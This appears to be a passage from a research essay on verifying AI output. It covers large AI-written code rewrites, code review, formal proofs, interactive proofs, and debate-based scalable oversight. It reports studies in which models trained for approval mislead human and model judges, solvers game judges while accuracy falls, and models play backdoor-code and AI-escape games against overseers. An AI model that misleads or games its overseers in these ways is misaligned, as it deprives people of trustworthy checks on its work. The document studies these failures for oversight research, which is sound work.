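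Sumner therefore relied mainly on other checks. Bun's existing tests made more than a million checks on the new program, and the developers didn't skip or delete any of the tests. Each change also went to at least two further copies of Claude, which saw only the change and were told to assume it was wrong. One of them noticed that the new code used a library to close a connection later but freed the connection's memory immediately. Sumner read much of the code beside the original and checked that the AI reviewers were catching real discrepancies.

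GitHub made a similar change to the software that runs its Copilot agent, as Toub (2026) describes in *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot*. The new version has more than 800,000 lines. According to Engineer's Codex (2026), in *The Codebase Rewrite is Back*, the team replaced one component at a time and put out 135 releases along the way, instead of switching to the whole new program at once. InfoQ's *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (2026) counts 128 *pull requests*, which are proposed changes that colleagues can review before they join the main program. If those contained all the new code, they averaged over 6,000 lines each, and each would take about 21 hours to read at the same pace. Teammates reviewed the work, but nobody read all of it, according to Jovanović (2026), in *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration*.

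The table compares these projects with two smaller ones, which Anthropic and Willison (2026) describe.

| Project | New code | Time | Main checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bun | about 780,000 lines | 11 days | Existing tests, AI reviewers, some human reading |
| GitHub Copilot's agent software | over 800,000 lines | 14.5 weeks | Automated tests, human review, gradual release |
| A Python program at Anthropic | 165,000 lines | a weekend | Eight staged checks, three rounds of AI review, a final comparison with the old program |
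| Part of a JavaScript engine | 25,000 lines | two weeks | Output identical to the old program's, byte for byte |

All four projects started from a working program, which made the answers much easier to check. Engineer's Codex points out that the old program serves as a specification. A developer can run both versions on the same input and compare the results. In *I shipped Rust, I can't write Rust*, Danjou relied on this to release a program translated into Rust without being able to write the language. Tools can also compare two compiled programs, prove that they behave alike outside certain cases, and show a developer each remaining difference to judge whether it is intended.

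Tests and comparisons still miss behaviour that nobody thought to examine. After the translation, developers found and fixed 19 new faults in Bun, or about one known fault per 41,000 lines. Bun's next version fixes 128 faults that were in the last Zig release, so the translation may well have made the program more reliable overall.

Most of the 19 came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. In Bun's Zig code, for instance, a line that begins with `assert` runs whatever is inside it and checks the result. The Rust equivalent, `debug_assert!`, disappears from the released program along with its contents. One such line also added a file to a list that Bun needed, so the released program stopped adding the file, and a feature that updates web pages during development sometimes failed. Familiar code is quicker to read, but a Zig programmer would recognise this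 pattern and probably move on without noticing the mistake.

Rust's compiler does some of the checking too, because it rejects ordinary code that uses memory after freeing it. But about 4% of the new Bun code is in blocks marked `unsafe`, where the programmer is responsible for following some of these rules. *99.8% test coverage, 0.2% undefined behavior* describes a function that marked a piece of text as staying in memory forever, when it might not. The compiler would therefore accept code that used the text after it was freed. The automatic checks missed the problem, which a person found and reported.

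A project written from scratch has no old version to compare against. OpenAI's *Harness engineering* describes a program of about a million lines, including tools and documentation, that agents built in five months while a small team directed them. The team merged about 1,500 pull requests, or 3.5 per engineer per day. Given the average size of a pull request, each engineer would have had to read more than 2,300 lines a day to keep up, which would take nearly eight hours at 300 lines an hour.

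### What happens to code review

He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, studied a software company where reviewers faced this pressure. In June 2025 its chief technology officer asked engineers to use AI to double the number of pull requests they merged. The researchers followed 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. By the end, output per developer had slightly more than doubled. AI raised output to between 1.5 and 2.09 times the earlier level, depending on how much of the company-wide rise one attributes to AI.

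The number of pull requests tripled, while the number of people reviewing them grew by only half. Each reviewer therefore handled about twice as many, and the company gave much of the work to AI reviewers.

| Share of pull requests with | Before (%) | After (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89 | 68 |
| A written comment from a human reviewer | 39 | 21 |
| An AI review | 19 | 84 |

The number of pull requests roughly tripled, so the number without human review grew faster than their share. For every 100 pull requests at the start, 11 had no human review. By the end there were about 310, and 99 had none, a ninefold increase. About half of all pull requests received a human approval without comment, both before and after. A reviewer may read a change carefully and approve it without comment, so these figures don't show how many changes a person followed.

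He and colleagues found no sign that quality suddenly fell. Developers did not undo a larger share of changes, and they were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a fix than with a new feature. But these measures can miss unnoticed faults and code that will be hard to change later. The company also had generous AI budgets and many new projects, so other companies might cope less well.

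Experiments on much shorter programs suggest that people often accept wrong code. In 2024 Jiaxin Wen and colleagues gave people a few minutes to judge a language model's solutions to programming problems. After the researchers trained the model on human feedback, people accepted its wrong programs about 18 percentage points more often, even though it had not become better at solving the problems. Its programs also became harder to read. The same year, Nat McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI found that a model trained to criticise code caught more bugs than paid human reviewers, but also reported bugs that didn't exist. Moving review to machines may therefore catch more errors but leave fewer people who know how the program works.

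AI-written tests don't fully solve the problem. daily.dev's *Ten months with Copilot Coding Agent in dotnet/runtime* summarises Microsoft's experience with 878 pull requests from an AI agent, of which the team merged 535. Review became the bottleneck there too. About two-thirds of the lines the agent added were tests, which the summary warns may treat incorrect behaviour as correct. If a model misunderstands the task and writes both the program and its tests, a wrong program can pass every test.

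### Reading the specification instead

A formal proof can cover every input, including those that nobody thought to test. Course notes from the University of Virginia explain that, by Rice's theorem, no automatic method can decide for every program whether its behavior has a given nontrivial property. But the solver can write a proof along with the program, and the verifier then only has to check it. LambdaClass' *The hitchhiker's guide to reading Lean 4 theorems* compares a theorem in Lean to a function. The programmer declares its inputs and output, and the proof is the code inside. As with the Riemann proof, a reader only has to examine the declaration and what it depends on.

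The best-known example is seL4, the core of an operating system, which controls the hardware and keeps other programs apart. In 2009 Gerwin Klein and colleagues proved that its 8,700 lines of C match a specification. The proof took about 200,000 lines of Isabelle, or 23 for each line of C. The specification had about 4,900 lines, more than half as many as the program. It describes what the system does without detailing how, which should make it easier to read, but it is too long to absorb at a glance. The proof assumed that the compiler, the hardware and some low-level code worked correctly.

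Experts spent years writing the 200,000-line proof that verified the seL4 kernel in 2009. The first machine-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis was 87 times as long, so proof length alone should no longer prevent developers from verifying a program like seL4. People would still have to decide whether the specification describes the system they want.

They can easily get this wrong, even for a program that sorts a list of numbers. Each row in the table adds a requirement to the ones above it.

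| The specification requires that | A bad program that meets it |
|---|---|
| No number in the output is smaller than the one before | Always returns an empty list |
| The output is as long as the input | Replaces every number with 0 |
| The output contains the same values as the input | Turns 3, 1, 3 into 1, 1, 3 |
| Each value appears as often as in the input | Tries every possible order until one is sorted |

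The last program always gives the right answer, but 20 numbers have about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ possible orders, so it could run for years. In *Proofs and programs*, Cook discusses the view that often any proof of a theorem will do, whereas one program can be much better than another that gives the same results. If speed, memory use or security matters, the specification has to include it.

A specification can also describe the task correctly but misdescribe the machine. Binary search finds an item in a sorted list by repeatedly looking halfway between two positions, `low` and `high`. The computer scientist Jon Bentley published a version that calculated the halfway point as (`low` + `high`)/2, along with a proof that it was correct. In 2006 Joshua Bloch reported that Java's standard library had contained the same calculation for about nine years and that it failed on very long lists. The largest whole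 number in Java's usual format is 2,147,483,647. If `low` is 1.2 billion and `high` is 1.6 billion, their sum is too large, and the computer gets about −1.5 billion instead. Bentley's proof holds for ordinary whole numbers, which have no upper limit.

When an automatic prover rejects a program, the developer has to work out whether the program or the specification is wrong, or whether the prover needs more help. AdaCore's *Explainable program proofs* notes that the reason for the rejection can be very hard to understand. A bad specification is even harder to notice when the proof succeeds, because nothing appears to be wrong.

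Some developers nevertheless expect people to concentrate on what a program should do. *Codex主管Tibo*, by 龙, reports an interview with Tibo Sottiaux, who leads OpenAI's coding system Codex. Sottiaux says that once people agree on what a component does and which rules it must always obey, they needn't care much about what happens inside it. He also says that AI models already review code better than people do, and that human discussion should focus on whether a change is worth making.

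This works only if people state all the rules that matter, and an old program is a poor substitute for those rules. Bun's translation copied a small error from the Zig version that let the program write one place past the end of a list. The translation also replaced a block size of 2,048 with a temporary value of 64, which stayed in place. This reduced the number of long filenames Bun could store from 8.4 million to 270,272, so real projects began to reach the old error. A comment beside the number marked it as a stand-in, so a person who read that line could have noticed the problem without understanding the rest of the program.

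## Can a verifier trust an answer without following it?

For some tasks, a few random checks can make a verifier almost certain of an answer, even if it follows none of the steps that produced it. But a reviewer who reads a few lines of a long program will usually miss a mistake elsewhere in it. Random checks work best when the question has an exact mathematical form. AI safety researchers have tried to extend this approach to questions that only human judgement can settle, by having two strong solvers argue before a weak judge.

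### Checking a product without multiplying

A matrix is a grid of numbers. Multiplying two matrices with 10,000 rows and columns by the schoolbook method takes a trillion multiplications. Rūsiņš Freivalds published a much cheaper way to check a claimed product in 1977. As Rao (2023), in *Lecture 13*, explains it, the verifier wants to know whether $AB=C$ and picks a column $r$ of random zeros and ones. It multiplies $B$ by $r$, multiplies $A$ by the result, and compares this with $C$ times $r$. If the claimed product is right, the two always agree. Take

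$$A=\begin{pmatrix}1&2\\3&4\end{pmatrix},\quad B=\begin{pmatrix}2&0\\1&2\end{pmatrix},\quad C=\begin{pmatrix}4&4\\10&9\end{pmatrix}.$$

The last entry of $C$ should be 8. If $r$ is (1, 1), then $Br$ is (2, 3), $A(Br)$ is (8, 18) and $Cr$ is (8, 19), so the verifier detects the error. If $r$ is (1, 0), $A(Br)$ and $Cr$ are both (4, 10), and the verifier misses it.

Each trial misses an error at most half the time. Suppose an entry in column $j$ of $C$ is wrong, and fix all of $r$ except its $j$th number. Changing that number from 0 to 1 changes the gap between the two sides by the size of the error, so the two sides can be equal for at most one of the two choices. The probability that twenty independent trials all miss an error is therefore at most 1/2²⁰, about one in a million. For the large matrices, twenty trials take about six billion multiplications instead of a trillion.

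The verifier has to understand why the test works, but it doesn't need to know how the solver found $C$. It must also keep $r$ secret until the solver has committed to an answer. A solver that knew $r$ would be (1, 0) could put anything in the second column of $C$ and still pass.

### Interactive proofs

In an *interactive proof*, the verifier asks the solver a series of random questions, and a solver that has made a false claim is almost certain to give an answer the verifier can refute. Thaler's *Proofs, Arguments, and Zero-Knowledge* (2023) describes a standard method for checking a very long sum, such as the number of combinations of true and false that make a logical statement true. The method turns the statement into a formula. For example, "$x$ or $y$" becomes $g(x,y)=x+y-xy$, which is 1 when the statement is true and 0 when it is false. Three of the four combinations make it true,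 but suppose the solver claims that all four do.

1. The verifier asks for $g(x,0)+g(x,1)$ as a formula in $x$. The right answer is $x+1$, but its values at 0 and 1 add up to 3, which would expose the lie. The solver sends $2x+1$ instead, whose values add up to 4.
2. The verifier picks a random number for $x$, say 5. The solver's formula gives 11, so the solver must now defend the claim that $g(5,0)+g(5,1)=11$. The true value is 6.
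3. The verifier asks for $g(5,y)$. The right answer, $5-4y$, would give 6, so the solver sends $5+y$.
4. The verifier picks a random number for $y$, say 3, and works out that $g(5,3)=-7$. The solver's formula gives 8, so the claim is false.

The false formulas agree with the true ones only at $x=0$ and $y=0$. If the verifier picks each number from a million possibilities, it will miss the false claim at most about twice in a million attempts. A statement with 100 unknowns has about 10³⁰ combinations but needs only 100 rounds. By the early 1990s, computer scientists had shown that interactive proofs can settle every problem a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. The solver may still have to do an impossible amount of work.

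The *PCP theorem* ("probabilistically checkable proof") lets a verifier check a proof without questioning the solver. In an ordinary proof of a million lines, one mistake can invalidate everything, and a verifier that reads 100 random lines has only a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding it. The theorem shows how to rewrite any formal proof in a longer, redundant form in which a false claim causes errors throughout. Each test reads a fixed number of symbols, however long the proof is, and a false claim fails at least half the tests. Twenty random tests again reduce the risk of accepting a false claim to about one in a million. This works only if the solver cannot change the text after learning where the verifier will look.

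According to Thaler, early versions of these methods would have taken the solver trillions of years even for very short computations. By 2023 they were efficient enough for some uses, such as public blockchains, although they still required a lot of computation from the solver. Some versions are *zero-knowledge*, which means they convince the verifier that a claim is true and reveal nothing else. For example, a verifier could become sure that a theorem has a proof without learning any of the proof's steps.

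All of this requires an exact formal statement. In the example, the verifier could evaluate "$x$ or $y$" at 5 and 3, and not only at true and false, because it had a formula. A lawyer can say whether a contract is fair, but nobody has a formula for that judgement, so a verifier can't evaluate it at numbers like these.

### One path through a huge argument

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed *debate* in 2018 for questions that depend on human judgement. Two equally strong solvers defend opposite answers. One breaks its answer into smaller claims, and the other picks a claim it considers false. They repeat this with the chosen claim until they reach one simple enough for the judge to settle.

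Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, give an example from software. One solver writes a large change to a program, and the other objects that a particular function returns the wrong value. The first traces the function step by step. The second disputes what one library call does, and the first cites the library's documentation. The second replies that the program uses a different version of the library, so the judge only has to look up which version the program uses.

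If every claim splits into ten at each of six levels, the full argument has a million smallest claims, but the judge reads only a single path to one of them. Similarly, in the chess win with 27,000 lines, the judge needs to see only one line if Black's side always picks the strongest reply.

If both solvers play perfectly, debate can settle the same problems as interactive proofs, even when some steps need human judgement. But perfect play requires the honest solver to always know which of its opponent's claims is false.

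### A mistake that neither solver can find

In 2020 Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update*, reported that this often fails when people debate. They called it the *obfuscated arguments problem*, and it arises under these conditions:

1. Both solvers know that the conclusion is false.
2. Only a few of the argument's steps are wrong, but they are enough to make it invalid.
3. The argument is so long that checking random steps would probably miss them.
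4. Neither solver knows where they are, so the honest one can say only that each step has a small chance of being wrong.
5. Some correct arguments are also long and depend on every step. A dishonest opponent can say that there must be a mistake somewhere in them too.
6. The honest solver can't convince the judge that its opponent would have found a mistake if there were one.

In both cases the judge sees a long argument in which nearly every step that anyone checks is right, so a judge who accepts the correct arguments will also accept the false ones.

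In factoring, for example, a quick calculation can show that a number is not prime without revealing its factors. If 8,051 were prime, 2 to the power 8,050 would leave a remainder of 1 when divided by 8,051. It leaves 2,274, so 8,051 is not prime. Suppose a dishonest solver claims that a 617-digit number, the product of two large secret primes, is prime. It divides the possible factors up to the square root into ten ranges and says that none of them contains a factor. The honest solver knows that exactly one of these ten claims is false, but to be sure of picking it every time, it would have to factor the number. A guess is right one time in ten, and if each chosen range is split into ten again, it takes more than 300 correct guesses in a row to get down to a single number.

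Barnes and Christiano did not think this example would cause trouble in practice, because a judge could learn that factoring is unusually hard. They were more worried about physics questions, such as one about a ball on a string. As far as they could tell, a dishonest debater could build an obfuscated argument for every physics question they studied. The debater picks related claims that are each probably true if the answer is right but have an even chance of being true if it is wrong. If the answer is wrong, ten such claims will all be true only about once in a thousand attempts, so the debater will almost certainly have some false premises to argue from, without knowing which they are.

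The honest arguments had also grown long. Two of them had about 30 claims each when less than half written out. The judge often had to be at least 99% confident about a single claim to favour the honest side. The experiments were informal and involved a small group of people, so they don't show how often AI solvers would find such arguments.

Compressed reasoning makes the problem worse. When an expert writes an argument out without the concepts the judge lacks, the argument's structure changes, and those concepts may no longer help the expert find a mistake in it.

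### Writing out every step

In 2024 Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras proposed *doubly-efficient debate*, which avoids obfuscated arguments by not splitting claims. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* gives the basic version. One solver writes out every step of its work, a second solver points to a step it says is wrong, and the judge checks that step. Each step is simple, so an honest second solver can find a mistake by going through the text. If the task is to review studies on caffeine and learning, the first solver predicts how an expert would judge each study, and the judge has to consider only the prediction the second solver disputes.

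This assumes that the solver can write its work as steps that people can judge, but a trained model may rely on learned shortcuts instead. Suppose it takes a million steps, each of which would need a million simpler steps to explain. A full explanation would have a trillion steps. Explaining only the disputed step would bring the total to two million, but the opponent would have to know which step to dispute, which is the obfuscated arguments problem again.

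### Asking for probabilities

Brown-Cohen and colleagues' *prover-estimator debate* keeps the splitting but doesn't require anyone to find the false claim.

1. One solver, the prover, splits its answer into parts.
2. The other, the estimator, gives the probability that each part is true.
3. The prover picks a part and says whether its probability is too high or too low. The debate continues with that part.
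4. In the last round, the judge settles a small claim. The prover earns more the further off the estimator was, but only if it named the right direction. Similar rewards in earlier rounds penalise an estimator whose probabilities are inconsistent.

In the factoring example, the estimator can give each of the ten claims a probability of 90%. The prover doesn't know which one is false, so it will probably pick a true one, where the estimator is off by only ten percentage points. The prover therefore gains very little from an obfuscated argument.

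However, the method also rejects some correct arguments. An honest prover is sure to do well only if it knows the answer to every part and its argument is *stable*. An argument is stable with parameter $\rho$ if the conclusion changes with probability at most $\rho\varepsilon$ whenever each part has a probability of at most $\varepsilon$ of being wrong. Suppose two-thirds of the studies of a drug show a benefit, and the claim is that most do. A quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong to overturn the claim, so $\rho$ is 4. For a proof with 100 steps that are all necessary, $\rho$ is 100, and a 1% chance of error in each step could make the proof invalid every time. The first version of the paper defined stability incorrectly, which invalidated its main theorem. A version dated July 2026 corrects this.

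The guarantee against dishonest provers also has weaknesses. The estimator needs more computing power than the prover, by a factor that includes $q\,2^{3q}$ when each claim splits into $q$ parts. This term is 128 for two parts and about ten billion for ten. The proof uses the right answers to construct a good estimator, so developers have to hope that training finds one without those answers. The guarantee holds on average rather than for every question. UK AISI, the British government's AI security institute, lists further open problems, including that the estimator can't offer counterarguments and that the prover has to estimate probabilities accurately to know which part to pick.

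### How much does one mistake matter?

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, October 2026) removed some of these weaknesses with a simpler method. The first solver splits its claim into parts and says which are true. The opponent wins at once if it can show that the conclusion is too sensitive to small errors. Otherwise it picks a part at random, favouring those that matter most.

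Suppose the claim is that most of 99 papers support a method, and the solver says that 66 do. If the claim is false, at least 17 of those 66 don't support it, so checking one at random has at least a one in four chance of finding an error. If the solver says that only 50 do, a single false entry is enough to reverse the conclusion, and the chance of finding it with a random check may be only 1 in 50. The opponent needs to understand how the parts support the conclusion but doesn't need to know which part is false.

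With $d$ levels of splitting, the opponent catches a false answer with probability at least $1/\rho^d$. For five levels with 99 parts each and $\rho=4$, that is 1 in 1,024, so over 5,000 debates the opponent would have a more than 99% chance of catching it at least once. The full argument would have about 9.5 billion claims at the lowest level. Li and colleagues also proved that a method that can only ask the judge questions, without knowing how the judge reaches a verdict, can't do fundamentally better on the same breakdown. When every part has to be true, $\rho$ is the number of parts, so picking parts at random saves almost no work.

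Debate also requires two equally able solvers, one of them honest. In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) consider this unrealistic. They show that one solver can be enough if the answer would stay the same with a small share of the human judgements wrong. If the answer would survive errors in 1% of them, the verifier needs on the order of a hundred judgements, however many the whole task involves. The result assumes that the solver can't break standard cryptography.

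Their example task is writing a legal contract, but a contract may depend on a single clause. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* describes how the New York official Robert Moses gained enormous power by placing a few key phrases in the laws he drafted. Random checks of such a text would probably miss those phrases.

### What if the solver just knows?

All the forms of debate above check reasoning that a solver can break into parts. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) argues that AI's advantage over people probably comes less from extra computation than from facts it has learned about the world. The paper suggests that AlphaFold can predict protein structures because it has learned regularities in natural proteins, not because it can solve the general problem.

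There may be no stable way to break such knowledge into parts. For example, asking a model about each contact in a protein separately would give the judge an argument that is very sensitive to small changes in the individual answers, even if the model's overall prediction were reliable. An argument based on how often similar predictions have been right might be stable, but it would give the judge a reason to trust the model without explaining the design.

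Lechner and colleagues also studied solvers that have to learn from a judge who sometimes makes mistakes. For any fixed number $d$, they constructed problems in which a good solver makes at most $d$ mistakes if the judge is always right. If the judge is wrong $k$ times, every solver can be forced to make a number of mistakes proportional to $dk$. With $d=10$ and 100 wrong verdicts, that is on the order of a thousand mistakes. These are worst cases, and solvers may make fewer mistakes in ordinary debates. Repeating a debate can average out random errors, but not a mistake that the judge makes every time. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* notes that both UK AISI and Anthropic have identified such systematic errors as a weak point of debate.

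### Experiments in 2026

Debate is usually compared with *consultancy*, in which a single model argues for an answer and the judge questions it. According to Zhang and colleagues, earlier experiments found that judges did worse under consultancy than under debate when the model had to defend the wrong answer half the time. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) found that debate also gives a weaker judge a better basis for rewarding a stronger model during training.

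The benefit of debate seems to depend on the judge. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports five experiments with 507 people and more than 40 experiments with language models, about ten scientific and technological discoveries. People who were less confident beforehand benefited more from debate. Weaker models mostly showed no comparable gains, and some became less accurate. This matters because developers would probably use models to judge most training examples, as human judgements are slow and expensive.

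Questions about a known discovery rarely need an argument with thousands of steps, so these experiments give some evidence that debate can help people but little about obfuscated arguments. A more direct test would mix long arguments containing a mistake that neither debater can locate with correct arguments of the same length.

### Which tasks fit

| Field | What a verifier can trust without following the solution | What these methods can't settle |
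|---|---|---|
| Games | A forced win, if an equally strong opponent has tried to refute it | Whether a better defence exists that neither side found |
| Biology | A conclusion that many independent studies support | Whether a new protein binds, which takes a laboratory test |
| Mathematics | A theorem with a formal proof | Whether the formal statement means what people intended |
| Software | That a program ran correctly or meets a formal specification | Whether the specification leaves out something that matters |

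Mathematics fits random checking best because its statements can be exact. It fits debate worst because one wrong step can invalidate a proof, so informal proofs are usually very sensitive to errors. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that solvers prove any mathematical claims in Lean and debate the rest.

Few questions in biology have an exact formal statement, but the evidence often comes from many separate experiments, so the conclusion can still hold if a few of them are wrong. A cryptographic proof could show that a network gave a protein design a certain score, but not that the design binds.

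Software raises both kinds of question. Many overlapping tests can make a stable argument that a program usually does what its users want. But its security depends on every part, because an attacker needs only one flaw. A debate about security would have to cover nearly all the code unless the solver can formally prove the required property.

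## How quickly does a verifier fall behind as the solver improves?

In theory, debate and random checks let a verifier judge a solver far more capable than itself. To see what happens in practice, researchers pair models of different strength and record how often the weaker one judges correctly. How fast its accuracy falls as the solver improves depends heavily on the task, and part of the decline has little to do with reasoning it can't follow.

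### Two ratings for each model

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, had language models play four games in which one side, called Houdini, tries to get something past an overseer, called the Guard. Each model played both roles and received a separate rating for each. The ratings work as in chess. If the Guard's rating is $E_G$ and Houdini's is $E_H$, the Guard should win with probability

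$$p=\frac{1}{1+10^{(E_H-E_G)/400}}.$$

If Houdini leads by 200 points, the Guard wins about 24% of the time, and if the lead is 400 points, it wins about 9% of the time.

These ratings measure skill at one game. Engels and colleagues measured general ability with ratings from Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two models' answers. They expected skill at a game to stay flat until a model is capable enough to play, then rise linearly with general ability, then level off when there is nothing left to learn. A simple counting game showed this pattern. Two players take turns adding between 1 and 4 to a running total, and whoever reaches 21 wins. A player who can always bring the total to 1, 6, 11 and 16 will win, and models that had discovered this strategy didn't play any better with more general ability. On a task with such a ceiling, a weak verifier can eventually catch up with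 any solver.

Where there is no ceiling, the outcome depends on the slopes of the two lines and on which side has the advantage when both are equally able. Suppose each extra point of general ability adds one point in either role, and the Guard has a 200-point advantage over an equally able Houdini. If Houdini's general ability is 400 points higher than the Guard's, Houdini is 200 points ahead in the game, and the Guard wins 24% of the time. Without its advantage, the Guard would win 9% of the time.

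Engels and colleagues also calculated whether a chain of overseers would do better, with each model checking a slightly stronger one that then becomes the next overseer. The chain succeeds only if every overseer wins its contest. In the example, adding one model of intermediate strength makes both contests even, so the chain succeeds 25% of the time, barely more than the 24% without the extra model. With a 400-point head start, the extra model raises the success rate from 50% to 58%, but with no head start it lowers the rate from 9% to 6%.

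The table gives their estimates for a general gap of 400 points, using the best number of links for each game.

| Game | The Guard's task | Role that gains more from general ability | Guard's success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Find the hidden opponent in a group | Guard | 13.5% |
| Debate | Pick the right answer after two models argue | Guard | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Notice a hidden fault in a program | Houdini | 10.0% |
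| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a role-play | Guard | 9.4% |

Debate looks far better than the rest, but a judge guessing at random would be right 50% of the time. The estimates for a 400-point gap also assume that the fitted lines continue beyond the data, because the models' general ratings ran from 1103 to 1377, so no pair was more than 274 points apart. The models date from early 2025 or before, and they were instructed to deceive, so a model trained to deceive may behave differently.

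The programming game also shows that a verifier's success rate can fall even if the solver isn't getting better at hiding faults. More capable models won more often as Houdini because more of their altered programs worked. Among working programs, the Guard was no more likely to miss the fault in those written by stronger models.

### Missing facts and missing skill

A verifier can be weaker because it lacks information or ability. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) compares the two. In three of its nine sets of questions, the debaters could read an article that the judge could not. Most judges did better after a debate than on their own because the debaters quoted the article, but they did better still when they could read it themselves. In five other sets, the judge saw everything the debaters saw but was less capable. On those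 sets, GPT-3.5 gained a little from debate, Gemini 1.0 Pro showed no clear gain, and the weakest judge, Gemma 7B, did better by answering alone. It is much harder for a debater to make up for a judge's missing skill in a few paragraphs than to supply a missing fact with a quotation.

Newer models sometimes help a less skilled judge, but the size of the skill gap between them doesn't predict when. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* tested five pairs of models, two on visual logic puzzles and three on programming. One copy of the stronger model proposed an answer and another criticised it. The table shows the percentage of problems each model solves alone and how many points the critic added to the judge's score for telling right answers from wrong ones.

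| Stronger model and judge | Stronger model solves | Judge solves | Gain from the critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash (logic) | 62.5 | 12.5 | 14.0 |
| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 (logic) | 60.5 | 28.8 | 15.7 |
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B (code) | 73.7 | 65.2 | 14.0 |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B (code) | 67.7 | 59.0 | 1.4 |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B (code) | 65.2 | 52.0 | −0.2 |

The third and fourth pairs have almost the same gap, yet the critic helped only one of the two judges. A critic helped when it was clearly better than the judge at recognising wrong answers and the judge checked its claims. The two judges that gained nothing mostly took the criticism on trust and checked less than they had without it. Five pairs are too few to establish a rule.

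When a verifier lacks the knowledge to ask useful questions, the answers it approves can even be right less often than the others. In *Trust but Verify* (2026), one model questioned another about its answers to Humanity's Last Exam. When GPT-5.5 answered and Gemini 3.1 Pro asked the questions, the answers marked as reliable were right 27.9 percentage points more often than the others. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered and the smaller Haiku 4.5 asked, they were right 7.1 points less often. Haiku could challenge Sonnet only on subjects Haiku had partial knowledge of, and it approved whatever it couldn't evaluate.

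A verifier's knowledge matters more for some questions than for others. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) used one model's disagreement with another to detect errors. A more capable second model detected more errors on trivia questions, but detection showed no clear trend with capability on multiple-choice exams or grade-school mathematics.

### Hard problems, hidden steps or convincing mistakes?

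When a verifier does worse with a stronger solver, the problems may be harder. The solver may also have left out steps the verifier needs, or learned to write wrong answers that look right. An experiment can separate these causes only if it changes one and holds the others fixed.

Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, had 15 models judge one another's solutions and compared solvers on the same problems to control for difficulty. Harder problems mainly made verifiers reject more correct solutions, often because they compared them with a wrong answer they had worked out themselves. Verifiers accepted more wrong solutions when the solver was stronger. Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong mathematics solutions by Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those by the much stronger Qwen3-32B, a drop that difficulty can't explain. The stronger solvers contradicted themselves less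 and carried an early mistake, such as a missed case, consistently through to the end.

A user may still be better off with the stronger solver. If the weaker solver is wrong on 50 problems in 100 and the verifier misses 32% of those errors, 16 wrong answers get past it. If the stronger solver is wrong on 10 and the verifier misses 83%, about 8 get past it. This reasoning fails if the solver chooses when to give a wrong answer.

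Madiraju (2026), in *Models Verify Sufficiency, Not Validity*, deleted a required calculation from worked solutions and asked four models whether the answer followed. They passed between 78% and 99% of these solutions. The largest model flagged 5% of them, compared with 29% of solutions to which Madiraju had added an invented fact. A verifier could often work out the missing step, so passing the solution was not always a mistake. Still, a solver has little incentive to include steps if the verifier rarely notices when they are missing.

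The easiest way to isolate persuasion is to train a solver for approval and compare its answers to the same kind of problems before and after. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), the experiment by Jiaxin Wen and colleagues mentioned above, did this with human judges. On its question-answering task, people accepted more wrong answers with complete confidence after the training. When the researchers trained a model on a more accurate reward, its wrong answers misled people far less often.

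*Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, 2026) tried the same idea with very small models and grade-school mathematics. One solver's approval rate rose from 57% to 91% during training, while its accuracy fell from 33% to 25%. In an example from another run, Randy drew 5 pictures, Peter 8 and Quincy 28, and the solution gave the total as 31 instead of 41. A stronger judge accepted it. The solution was complete and easy to follow, but the judge didn't check the sum.

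Wang also tested whether the gap between judge and solver matters more than the judge's own ability. A judge with a larger lead over its solver was fooled two to four times sooner than a more able judge with a smaller lead. This suggests that a verifier's own ability matters more, but Wang tested only 12 pairings and could not rule out the gap as the explanation. In nearly all the pairings the judge was at least as large as the solver, so the result may not apply to much stronger solvers.

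*More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) gives a way to tell whether a solution's text has swayed a judge. A judge that solves each problem without seeing the solution, and accepts only answers that match its own, can accept a wrong answer only when it makes the same mistake. If it is right on 70% of the problems, it accepts at most 30% of wrong answers. If it accepts more than that when it reads the solutions, reading them has changed its verdicts. One of Wang's judges could solve about 60% of the test problems alone but ended up accepting at least 98% of wrong answers. Its own mistakes are unlikely to explain a rate that high, even if it was worse at the problems the solver got wrong.

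None of these experiments measures how much of the decline comes from compressed reasoning. To do so, researchers could take a strong solver's solutions, right and wrong, fill in the missing steps without changing anything else, and see how much the verifier's accuracy recovers.

### What human judges do

Human judges' existing beliefs and their assumptions about the model affect their verdicts. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, people chose between two statements about unfamiliar technology, such as "mirror life", while Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides. Guessing would score 50%. Their accuracy rose from 41% to 58% with debate, but went from 51% to 49% under consultancy, with a single adviser. The best result, 65%, came from a weighted vote of several judges and still left about a third of the verdicts wrong.

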